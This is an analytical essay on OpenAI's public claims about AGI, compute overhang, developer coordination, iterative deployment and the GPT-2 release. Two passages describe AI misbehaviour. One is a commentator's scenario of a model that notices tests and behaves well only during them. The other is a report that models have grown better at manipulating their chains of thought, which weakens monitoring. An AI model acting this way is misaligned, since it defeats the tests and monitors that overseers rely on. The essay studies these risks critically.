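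OpenAI's own record suggests that this is a serious possibility. In November 2026, its chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It proposes log-perplexity, where a lower score means better predictions, as a common yardstick for developers. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 scored about the same almost three years later, although it was far more capable. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come from later stages of training and from the shift to models that reason step by step.

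The scores show that a company can make its systems much more capable without better pretraining, although those later stages use computing power too. The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged that it had tested the models on a small amount of text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was partly an artefact, though thezvi doubted this.

In Alexander's version of the argument, the solution to the problem of better methods is to look for them early, so that few are left for an AGI to find. Whether this works depends on how many there are. After nearly four years of intense, well-funded research following ChatGPT, Pachocki did not think researchers were running out of methods to find. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reported his view that simple ideas have often gone unnoticed for years, and that an "avalanche" of fundamental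 advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, with AI doing part of the research.

The forecast by OpenAI's chief scientist may prove wrong. If it is right, the rush of the preceding years has not used up the easy improvements, and a limited supply of chips will slow the takeoff less than the 2023 footnote implied. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its scores during 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, so chips are still one factor among several.

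### Are a few developers easier to coordinate?

Altman's other reason for wanting AGI soon is easier coordination, which does not involve an overhang. Projects that need enormous data centres are few and easy to see. It also helped that, at the beginning of 2023, the companies that could train the most advanced models were all in Western countries, and several of their leaders said openly that AI might be catastrophic.

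Each of these advantages might fade with time. Profits attract new companies, and employees leave to start their own. Chinese laboratories might catch up, and an agreement between rivals in two hostile countries is harder to reach and verify. The number of pairs of developers that need to trust each other also grows quickly, from six with four developers to 190 with twenty. If developers will have to agree to slow down, it would be better to face that need while there are still only four of them.

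In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast the capability of the best systems grows each year. Much of the coordination argument's strength comes from agreements like this, because they would let developers choose a slower takeoff even without a shortage of chips.

Companies that hurry now can also save their lead for later. Alexander reconstructed an argument for doing this but did not accept it. The argument assumes that the most careful developers are two years ahead of the less careful ones. If they used that lead to slow down now, alignment researchers would get two more years with harmless chatbots, whereas slowing down just before AI becomes dangerous would give them two more years with systems close to the dangerous ones.

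He found that the leads did not last. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within a few months of OpenAI releasing its own, and small companies soon matched its image generator. In his view, OpenAI had advanced the whole field and set off the race that people worried about AI had hoped to avoid.

ChatGPT further weakened the coordination argument, because its success showed every large technology company what it stood to gain. The number of developers near the frontier depends on how attractive the business is, as well as on the date. A company that hastens AGI by selling popular products may also speed up its competitors.

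OpenAI could fairly answer that its rivals were already at work. Developing a large language model from nothing takes more than a few months, so how quickly others caught up suggests that they had started well before ChatGPT. Without OpenAI there might have been a race anyway, perhaps led by companies less willing to discuss the danger. It is hard to measure how much OpenAI added to the race, because nobody can observe what would have happened if it had not released ChatGPT.

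Alexander also considered whether hurrying might bring a useful scare. An AI system may do something frightening, perhaps kill a few people, and the shock could lead governments and companies to cooperate. This would be better five years before the most dangerous systems exist than five months before. Going fast early might lengthen that interval, but only if governments respond well, and he was not confident that they would.

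By the end of 2026 there was some evidence about how developers behave when they think the danger is near. On 30 November, the same day Altman and Brockman asked for limits, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. His company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Microsoft had already followed OpenAI in publishing a log-perplexity score, 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base. Having so few leading companies helps, because a handful of executives could start this conversation in public within days.

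But they had not agreed on a common limit. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI complained it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questioned whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would accept a cap based on perplexity. Open-weight developers are the kind of newcomers that the coordination argument warned about, and they were already active before any agreement existed.

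### Is the time gained spent on safety?

Hurrying certainly leaves researchers less time before AGI. Whether that hurts them depends on how useful the time would have been. The alignment researchers Alexander spoke to said they already had plenty of work to do on existing systems. More advanced models might help somewhat, but the researchers would rather understand the current ones before the next generation came out. One told him that the case for speeding up had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did.

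This sample is small and informal, but it bears directly on the premise about the value of time. Although experiments on stronger systems may be more valuable in principle, researchers who have not finished studying one generation will still have unsolved problems when the next arrives.

The trade also assumes that companies will use the later years for safety. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team gives reason to doubt this. OpenAI set up the team in 2023 to work out how to control AI far smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune (2024) reported that five people familiar with the team's work supported his account, and that one source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Competition for chips was one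 cause of the shortage that was supposed to keep the takeoff slow, and that shortage also affected safety researchers.

A company might behave better once its systems are plainly dangerous, but Alexander worried that the whole plan depends on this. Developers have to use their lead to do safety work just when their products are most profitable, and governments have to react sensibly. If either fails, the world has given up the early years for no benefit.

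### The argument after 2023

In a TED talk in April 2023, two months after the footnote, Brockman used a similar argument to defend OpenAI's habit of releasing systems early. He argued that computers and algorithms keep improving whether or not anyone combines them, so holding back creates an overhang, and whoever finally combines them will have something very powerful that nobody has had time to get used to.

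After that, OpenAI's leaders seem to have stopped relying on the argument in public. Altman did not use it in *The Intelligence Age*, *Reflections*, *Three Observations* or *The Gentle Singularity*, and it does not appear in NDTV Profit's account of the November 2026 proposal. Altman or Brockman may well have repeated it in one of their many long interviews. Neither is known to have publicly withdrawn it.

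In the 2023 footnote, a limited supply of computing power was a safeguard, but in later years Altman wanted more of it. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sam Altman*), he said computing power would be "the currency of the future" and perhaps the most precious commodity in the world. In *The Intelligence Age* he argued that it had to become cheap and abundant if AI was to reach as many people as possible.

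The overhang argument still matters for OpenAI's November 2026 proposal. If all the leading laboratories stop at an agreed level of capability for two years while the computing power available for training grows 3.7-fold a year, they can immediately make their training runs nearly fourteen times larger when they lift the limit. In 2023 Altman might have given this as a reason not to stop.

Pachocki's proposal would reduce the danger by setting a series of limits. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that they can understand and monitor their systems, so they could not use all the accumulated computing power in a single jump. This could keep a takeoff slow even with plenty of chips, but only if every developer capable of a large training run respects the limits.

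## What did OpenAI claim when it said it knew how to build AGI?

In the 2023 post, Altman warned that OpenAI's progress "could hit a wall". On 5 January 2025 he wrote in *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog, that the company knew how to build AGI. Most of *Reflections* is about other things, such as the launch of ChatGPT, its growth to more than 300 million weekly users, and his dismissal by the board in November 2023. The claims about AGI and superintelligence take up two short paragraphs near the end, and he gives no argument for them.

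### What it means to know how

Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". This is a claim about the company's knowledge, not a forecast. OpenAI could know how to build AGI and still take decades to do it, or never raise the money. VentureBeat (2025) noted that the post gives no timeline for AGI.

Altman gave a rough date in a Bloomberg interview from about the same time, which TIME quoted. He said AGI would "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's term as president, which runs until January 2029. He also said that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", so the forecast is unclear too.

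"Know how" could also mean either that OpenAI had a complete method and needed only chips, money and time to carry it out, or that it had found an approach it expected to lead to AGI, with research problems still to solve. The rest of the post favours the second, weaker reading. Near the top, Altman wrote, "There is still so much to understand, still so much we don't know", and he later wrote that he expected AI development to take more twists and turns.

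Many people online took the stronger reading, or went beyond it. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, reported that posts by OpenAI employees had fed a rumour that the company had already built AGI in secret. On 17 January, Noam Brown, a leading OpenAI researcher, wrote that there were good reasons for optimism but that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". Three days later, Altman told his followers to cut their expectations "100x" and wrote, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it."

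A company can know how to build something it hasn't yet built, so Altman was not retracting anything. Brown's remark is harder to reconcile with the blog post. If OpenAI had to solve some of the unsolved problems to build AGI, it did not have a complete method.

Even on the weaker reading, the claim differed in substance from what OpenAI said in 2023. If its methods had stalled before AGI, its 2023 statements would have held up, but the confidence it expressed in January 2025 would have proved misplaced.

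### Which AGI?

Altman referred to AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" without defining the term, and journalists supplied different definitions. VentureBeat used OpenAI's 2023 wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". TIME used an older definition from the company's Charter. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* gave the Charter's wording and added a profit target from OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Nolan described AGI as an AI that could perform any intellectual task a human can. A month earlier, the episode notes for The New York Times' *DealBook Summit* (2024) had described it as a machine able to do anything the human brain can do.

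OpenAI's oldest definition of AGI is in its 2018 Charter, which sets out the principles it follows in pursuing its mission. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI kept this definition when it began using the 2023 one, which also appears on its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI*.

A system could meet one of the two definitions without meeting the other. A system that answered every question better than a specialist, but waited for a person to tell it what to do next, might count as generally smarter than humans. It would fail the Charter's test because it isn't autonomous. A collection of agents that did most existing jobs better than people, but couldn't learn an unfamiliar one, might pass the Charter's test without being generally smarter than humans.

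The contract with Microsoft needed a more measurable definition of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

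Accounts of this undisclosed agreement differ. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the agreement included a requirement similar to the Charter's, that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, in addition to the profit target. The added requirement matters because a popular chatbot might earn $100 billion without meeting it. TIME added that the decision lay within the "reasonable discretion" of OpenAI's board.

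The target was also a long way off. OpenAI did not expect a profit until 2029, when it thought its yearly revenue might reach $100 billion. If it then kept a fifth of that revenue as profit each year, making $100 billion in profit would take five years. The board might not have had to wait that long, because the reported test requires only that the systems be able to generate the profits.

| Definition | What must be true | Who decides | Could the January 2025 claim meet it? |
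|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2018 | Highly autonomous systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Perhaps, if physical work doesn't count |
| Company post, 2023 | AI systems are generally smarter than humans | Nobody named | Yes, most easily |
| Microsoft contract, 2023, as reported | OpenAI's systems can generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors | OpenAI's board; from October 2025, an expert panel as well | Hardly, since profits depend on prices, costs and competitors |

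"Traditionally" refers to the Charter, which was almost seven years old when Altman wrote. Much valuable work is physical, and a company can know how to train a language model without knowing how to build a robot that can install a kitchen. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as performing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" at least as well as a human. That is easier to meet than the Charter's definition, which does not exclude physical work and requires AI to outperform humans rather than match them.

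The 2023 definition fits the January claim best, partly because it doesn't specify which humans the system must beat, or at which tasks.

The contract changed twice more. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Fortune wrote that Microsoft was reportedly worried it might do so too early. OpenAI (2025) then announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI did not specify in the announcement what standard the panel would apply, and in February 2026 the two companies said only that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed.

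On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, though the announcement does not mention AGI. In his statement of principles, published the day before, Altman used the term twice without defining it.

So AGI had apparently lost most of its commercial importance for the two companies. Its definition still mattered for the Charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A lower standard for AGI could make that promise apply sooner.

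### Why OpenAI was confident

Altman opened *Reflections* by saying that the field had moved on to "the next paradigm of models that can do complex reasoning". He meant models such as o1, which OpenAI had released in preview in September 2024, and o3, which it was testing by December.

Developers first pretrain a reasoning model to predict text. Then they give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as problems in mathematics or programming. The model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Training makes that kind of reasoning more likely if the answer is right and less likely if it is wrong. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its results. After enough problems, the model gets better at breaking a task into parts and catching its own mistakes.

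The method gives developers two new ways to use computing power. They can train the model on more problems or let it think longer about each one. Brown called o1 "a new scaling paradigm" and said OpenAI was still early in scaling it. If capability keeps rising with computing power, building AGI would depend largely on buying enough computing power.

The writer Gwern Branwen went further in a post that fuelled the January rumours. He argued that reasoning models could produce the data needed to train more advanced models. When a model solves a hard problem, its successor can learn from the worked solution. He guessed that OpenAI's next models might be able to automate AI research. Neither Altman's post nor Brown's supports that guess, but his argument is one reason people who followed the technology closely could find Altman's confidence plausible.

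In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 a research project called RLSlow produced the first results that made OpenAI confident it could scale the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, thinking about the "sobering fact" that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. The results came more than a year before the public saw o1 and about eighteen months before *Reflections*.

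Pachocki's account suggests that Altman was not simply reacting to the excitement about o3. But Pachocki wrote it three years later, after the approach had succeeded, and people tend to remember their successful bets as more certain than they felt at the time. The confidence he describes is also more modest than Altman's. He was confident that a training method would scale, and he expected to see the smarter machines "in our lifetime", which could mean decades.

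The method works best when somebody can check the answer, and Pachocki acknowledges that current algorithms generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. A proof is right or wrong, but nobody can judge a decision to hire someone or drop a product until months later, if ever. Much of the most valuable work is similarly hard to judge, so this weakness bears directly on the Charter's definition.

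Pachocki also describes AI as "grown more than designed", and large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them. A farmer knows how to grow wheat without being able to predict every harvest or explain the plant's chemistry. OpenAI may have known how to build AGI in the same sense, with much less understanding than an engineer has of a bridge.

Sceptics objected to the confidence more than to the method. According to TIME, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, rejected the idea that AGI was "basically a solved problem". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that "any categorical declarations just feel sort of ungrounded to me" when discussing whether today's hardware would be enough for AGI. He mentioned robotics as one source of doubt. Microsoft had a financial interest in OpenAI not declaring AGI early,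 but his point about robotics holds regardless, because it concerns work that a reasoning model can't do.

TIME also cited a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, who collectively gave a 10% chance that AI would outperform humans at most tasks by 2027. The survey predates o1, so it doesn't reflect OpenAI's new evidence. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, who each ran a competitor of OpenAI, thought AI might outsmart humans by 2026.

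### Was superintelligence a new aim?

After the sentence about agents in the workplace, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "beginning to turn" its aim past AGI and towards superintelligence. TIME noted that the company had previously described its mission as building AGI, not superintelligence, and suggested that its position might have changed.

The goal of superintelligence, at least, was not new. Altman ended the 2023 post by calling the successful transition to a world with superintelligence perhaps the most important project in human history. OpenAI's proposal for governing superintelligence and its Superalignment team followed later that year.

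Altman's description of OpenAI's role changed. In 2023, he described the transition as a task for humanity and hoped that his company would contribute "an AGI aligned with such flourishing". In 2025, he made superintelligence the company's own aim, though this committed OpenAI to very little. "Beginning to turn our aim" could describe a dozen researchers changing projects. Altman named no budget, team or date, and earlier in the post he had written that OpenAI's vision would not change, only its tactics.

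In 2023 Altman wrote that AGI could increase abundance, turbocharge the global economy and help discover new scientific knowledge. In 2025 he credited much the same benefits to superintelligence, writing that superintelligent tools could massively accelerate scientific discovery and massively increase abundance and prosperity. If he no longer expected AGI to bring these changes, he was probably using the word for a weaker system than before.

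### AGI that would matter less

Altman had spent a year telling audiences to expect a less dramatic AGI. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, he said that AGI "will change the world much less than we all think" and that it would change jobs much less too, as VentureBeat (2024) and CNBC Africa reported. He predicted that when AGI arrived, people would "freak out for two weeks" and then go back to their lives. He thought people no longer agreed on what AGI meant.

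Altman returned to the theme at the DealBook Summit in New York in December 2024, a month before *Reflections*. McKay, in *OpenAI's Altman*, reports that Altman expected AGI within a few years but with less immediate effect on society than many people thought. TIME quotes him as saying that AGI could arrive while "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", and that there would then be "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence".

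These remarks are hard to reconcile with the Charter's definition. If a system outperformed humans at most economically valuable work, jobs would change little only if employers left most of that ability unused. They might for some years, because firms are slow to reorganise, the law requires a human in some roles, and many customers prefer one. Without such obstacles, an AGI that left the world mostly the same would have to be weaker than the one the Charter defines.

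Altman's own explanation fits the weaker AGI better. He said that a long stretch of progress would remain after the point "we call AGI", which leaves the largest changes for later. He did not say that employers would be slow to adopt it. OpenAI had not altered the Charter, but its chief executive was using the word differently. The change matters because a less capable system would now be enough to make the January claim true.

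Altman later suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that OpenAI might already have reached AGI. In remarks reproduced by Windows Central, he proposed agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far, and described a "fuzzy period" in which some people think AGI exists and others don't. He then offered a possible definition of superintelligence as a system that can do a better job than any person as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company, or a scientist running a very large laboratory.

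Altman also said on the podcast that "we never defined" AGI. That was roughly true if he meant that the field had never agreed on a definition. But OpenAI itself had published one definition in 2018 and another in 2023, and had reportedly signed a contract containing a third.

If everyone accepted his proposal, the claim in *Reflections* would be true, since a company that has built AGI must have known how to build it. But it would be true because people had agreed to use the word "AGI" that way, and nobody would have had to show that any system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

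OpenAI's official texts did not adopt the proposal. *Ten years* (2025), an anniversary post published that December, described itself as reflections on the path toward AGI and said "we have a shot to succeed at our mission". In September 2026, Pachocki listed giving everyone "a personal AGI" among the company's three main goals, which treats AGI as a product OpenAI has yet to deliver.

That same month, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Brockman said that people could eventually see Astra as the start of AGI. This was a cautious claim that no test could disprove, because it concerns what people may one day say. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AGI had already gone by, unless AGI has no clear starting point and each speaker chose a different point in a gradual transition.

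Pachocki's essay gives a better reason for paying less attention to the threshold. He argues that AI can be very useful or very dangerous if it surpasses enough human abilities, even if it doesn't match them all. A model might find software flaws faster than any expert and still be unable to run a small shop, so no single date would mark when it became generally smarter than humans. This is a sound objection to the term "AGI", but it applies equally to Altman's use of it in January 2025.

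### Did agents join the workforce in 2025?

The most testable sentence in *Reflections* is Altman's forecast that "we may see" the first AI agents start work in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". TIME described agents as systems that carry out specific tasks without human intervention, potentially for days at a time.

With the word "may" in it, the forecast would be consistent with almost any result. A handful of agents doing paid work would also be enough to count as the "first." OpenAI began selling agents in 2025, including Operator, which could use a web browser, and Codex, which could write software. On a generous reading, the part about joining the workforce came true.

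The part about output is much more doubtful. Checking it would require figures showing that, by the end of 2025, agents had led companies to produce noticeably more, or different things. A company's use of an agent shows only that it hopes for such an effect. The Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* included a discussion of when AI would mostly run entire divisions of companies. That is a far higher standard than the one in the forecast, but it was still a question about the future.

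The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI itself in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached its highest level in mid-August since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Several internal teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now did much of that work. This looks like a material change in how one company operates, although the number of experiments doesn't measure research results. OpenAI also makes the agents, so it knows them better than any customer does and has an interest in showing that they work.

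Even there, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours required at least one human intervention. Agents completed fewer than half of these tasks alone, and their share of all attempts must have been lower, since the figure excludes failures. Researchers handed over very little high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities.

TIME described agents as able to work alone for days, which they still could not do reliably by September 2026. Altman's wording was looser, and by that standard the first agents had probably joined the workforce on time. OpenAI's figures don't show that agents materially changed what companies produced in 2025, and its best evidence of such a change dates from summer 2026.

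## Did OpenAI change its mind about whether AGI would come suddenly?

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a March 2025 document on the principles behind its safety work, OpenAI said it had changed its mind. It had once viewed the development of AGI as "a discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now viewed the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". OpenAI did not say when its view changed or who had held the older one.

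The newer view doesn't rule out a sudden jump. If successive systems scored 10, 12, 14, 60 and 62 on some test of usefulness, the one that scored 60 would be both a point along a series and a sudden jump. Progress is continuous only if the steps are also small. OpenAI also didn't expect AGI to matter less than it had before. It thought the world after AGI would probably differ more from today's world than today's world differs from the 1500s.

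### What each view implies for safety

If AGI arrives in one jump, developers can learn little about it from weak systems. They can still build the right habits for a dangerous system by treating weak ones as though they were dangerous, with what OpenAI called "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". If AGI instead arrives in small steps, each system resembles the next, so developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. On this view, OpenAI wrote, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

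Continuous progress does not by itself justify public release. Smooth progress means that lessons carry over, but a company can learn many of them from its own testers or a few hundred trusted users. Public release also exposes misuse that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says the company had prepared for people using GPT-3 in political influence operations, but was less prepared for racist role-play and spam about dubious medical products.

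Releases also have effects that don't depend on whether progress is continuous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a rush of interest in AI and spending on it, and helped turn OpenAI into a product company.

OpenAI hedged its position by acknowledging that it could be wrong about how progress would unfold. It said it would not assume that current training methods produce aligned systems by default, and it called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. OpenAI also said that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might restrict the model to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed without releasing the AI itself.

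### How old is the newer view?

OpenAI had publicly held this view for at least two years. Altman's 2023 post already called the first AGI a point along a continuum, in nearly the same words. The policy of learning from releases is even older. In 2022, OpenAI wrote that its approach to deployment "emphasizes continuous iteration".

There is some evidence that OpenAI's leaders once believed AGI would arrive suddenly. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post that predates OpenAI, Altman wrote that progress might look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical", though he added that it might be more gradual. In a January 2016 email reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, Sutskever discussed an article about a "hard takeoff", meaning a very fast one. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous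 with a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

Two of OpenAI's founders took the possibility of a sudden takeoff seriously, but neither wrote that he expected one. If OpenAI as a whole ever expected one, it had changed its mind by February 2023.

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI changed what it concluded from the idea that AI progress would be continuous, and its emphasis moved towards release. In the 2023 post, OpenAI said it was "becoming increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment of our models" as they approached AGI, and warned that its decisions would require more caution than many users would like. In 2025, it associated unusual caution with the view it had given up, that AGI would come suddenly. The two positions are compatible, because a company can become more cautious as its systems grow more powerful without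 being more cautious than their power warrants.

### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's example of caution under the older view was GPT-2, a language model it announced on 14 February 2019 and at first withheld. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training. It could write a page of coherent text, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It also wanted researchers to discuss when to publish such work. OpenAI admitted that it was not sure its decision was right, and did not mention AGI arriving suddenly.

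OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. The August findings come from its follow-up, and the November findings come from its final release post.

| Stage in 2019 | Parameters in the released version | What OpenAI did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Withheld the full model because of possible misuse |
| May | 355 million | Adopted staged release and shared larger versions with selected partners |
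| August | 774 million | In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles; more than five groups had replicated the model |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the August version; no strong evidence of misuse |

The small difference between the last two ratings made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

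Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected to the company's new account of this history. He wrote that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, and that no part of it had rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

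The 2019 documents mostly support him. OpenAI said then that staged release would give people time to assess the models and evaluate the effects after each stage, which is very close to how it later described iterative deployment. But his account is a little generous about the beginning, because OpenAI announced no staged plan in February, and MIT Technology Review described the May decision as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

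OpenAI's account is also partly right, because it did treat GPT-2 as practice. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, and quoted its Charter's expectation that safety concerns would lead it to publish less in future. But it expected those concerns to "grow over time", and a developer can practise for gradually increasing dangers as well as sudden ones.

OpenAI seems to have edited the disputed passage soon after publishing it. The version thezvi quoted described the caution as "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power, which the later text changes to "outsized". This softens the criticism, but the passage still presents GPT-2 as a case of more caution than its apparent power called for. The earlier version also said that OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2, which the later text corrects to "initially didn't release".

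Brundage also asked whether the caution was excessive given what people knew in 2019. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* quotes him as conceding that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but not that it would have been responsible. If the chance of serious harm had been 5%, and the harm would have been a hundred times as bad as waiting nine months, then waiting would have been the better choice, even though it would have proved unnecessary nineteen times out of twenty.

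Jack Clark, another co-author of the announcement, was more critical of such reasoning. In a 2024 retrospective quoted by Willison, he warned against using "imagined future risks" to justify present policy. He worried mainly about giving governments powers they would not give back, but he still supported GPT-2-era proposals for governments to monitor AI.

Brundage feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. But OpenAI's statement also includes an opposing principle, that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. Only its decisions about particular models show how it weighs the two. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

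### Continuity in numbers

A month before the safety statement, Altman had put the case for continuous progress in quantitative form. *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025) makes these claims about the economics of AI:

- A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.
- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months.
- The social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential".

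Under the logarithmic rule, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. "Super-exponential" means that each equal step in intelligence multiplies value by more than the previous step did. Suppose a tenfold increase in resources adds ten points, and that the first such step multiplies value by 10, the next by 20 and the next by 40:

| Resources | Intelligence | Value | Value per dollar |
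|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10 | $50 million | $0.50 |
| $1 billion | 20 | $500 million | $0.50 |
| $10 billion | 30 | $10 billion | $1 |
| $100 billion | 40 | $400 billion | $4 |

If every step had multiplied value by only 10, even the largest system would return 50 cents on the dollar, and investors would have no reason to pay for it. Altman saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future. That conclusion depends on his claim about value, for which he gave no evidence.

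He based the claim about intelligence on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to computing power and data. He called these laws accurate over many orders of magnitude. But they mainly forecast how well a model predicts text, and developers can't tell from a better score which new abilities will come with it. Under the rule, intelligence also rises smoothly with resources rather than time, so a developer who could suddenly use a hundred times as much computing power, as in a compute overhang, would gain twenty points at once.

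To support his claim that costs fall tenfold a year, Altman pointed out that the price per token, a short piece of text, fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At a tenfold annual rate, the price would have fallen only about 22-fold over those sixteen months, so the drop he cited is roughly seven times larger than his rule predicts. Prices also depend on competition, and one pair of models can't establish a yearly rate.

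A steady fall in price can have abrupt effects. If a person charges $5 for a task and an AI system costs $8, the employer hires the person. If the system costs 80 cents a year later, the employer would probably switch to it. Altman imagined an agent as capable as a fairly junior software engineer, and then a million of them. Once one such agent works, making the rest requires only computing power. Still, he expected that the world "will not change all at once; it never does", and in June, as TechRadar reported, he wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit".

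Altman's definition of AGI may also partly explain why he describes its arrival as gradual. *Three Observations* defines AGI as a system that can tackle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". This doesn't specify how complex the problems must be or how many fields are required, so there is no particular moment at which AGI could suddenly arrive.

### Have there already been jumps?

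thezvi supported releasing models step by step for the time being, with proper precautions, but thought OpenAI was far too confident that progress would be continuous. He counted GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for producing long research reports, as plausible jumps that had already happened. GPT-2 was another. Critics had wanted the full model at once, when nobody knew what it would do, and withholding it let OpenAI find out while it could still change course.

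He was more worried about future jumps. Greater capability could defeat safety methods that work on today's systems and make failures much more dangerous at the same time. For example, a model that can't tell when it is being tested will behave the same way in tests and in use, but a more capable one might notice the tests and behave well only during them. Until then, each test would have been more reassuring than the last. He therefore thought iterative deployment was valuable only if developers used it partly to work out when to stop.

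The best reply is that steady improvement can look like a jump. Suppose a job has twenty steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 12% of jobs, while one that is right 99% of the time finishes about 82%. Customers would see a useless product become useful, but a developer who measured accuracy on each step would have expected the change. Similarly, o1 looked like a jump to the public, but OpenAI had watched its reasoning models develop since mid-2023. This supports releasing early versions, or at least publishing early results.

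But the reply depends on developers measuring the right things and on successive models not differing too much. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them. He said some of OpenAI's systems might differ significantly from anything it had deployed before, and he found its argument to the contrary unconvincing.

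By September 2026, one of OpenAI's safety methods was weakening as its models improved. The company monitors its models' chains of thought, and tries not to train the models on how that reasoning looks, so that they have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reported that OpenAI's ability to rely on this was "progressively diminishing". Models had become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and could do more without writing out their reasoning. This fits thezvi's warning about trends that reverse, although the decline was gradual enough for OpenAI to notice it.

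Pachocki also expected "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" within a few years. He was comparing them with the progress since 2023, so each jump could consist of many small steps. He still called for "extreme caution", though OpenAI had linked such caution to a belief in sudden change in March 2025.

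## What does "The Gentle Singularity" say, and how have its predictions fared?

Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* on 10 June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and that the world was so far much less weird than one would expect. Three months earlier, OpenAI had described AGI as one point along a series of systems.

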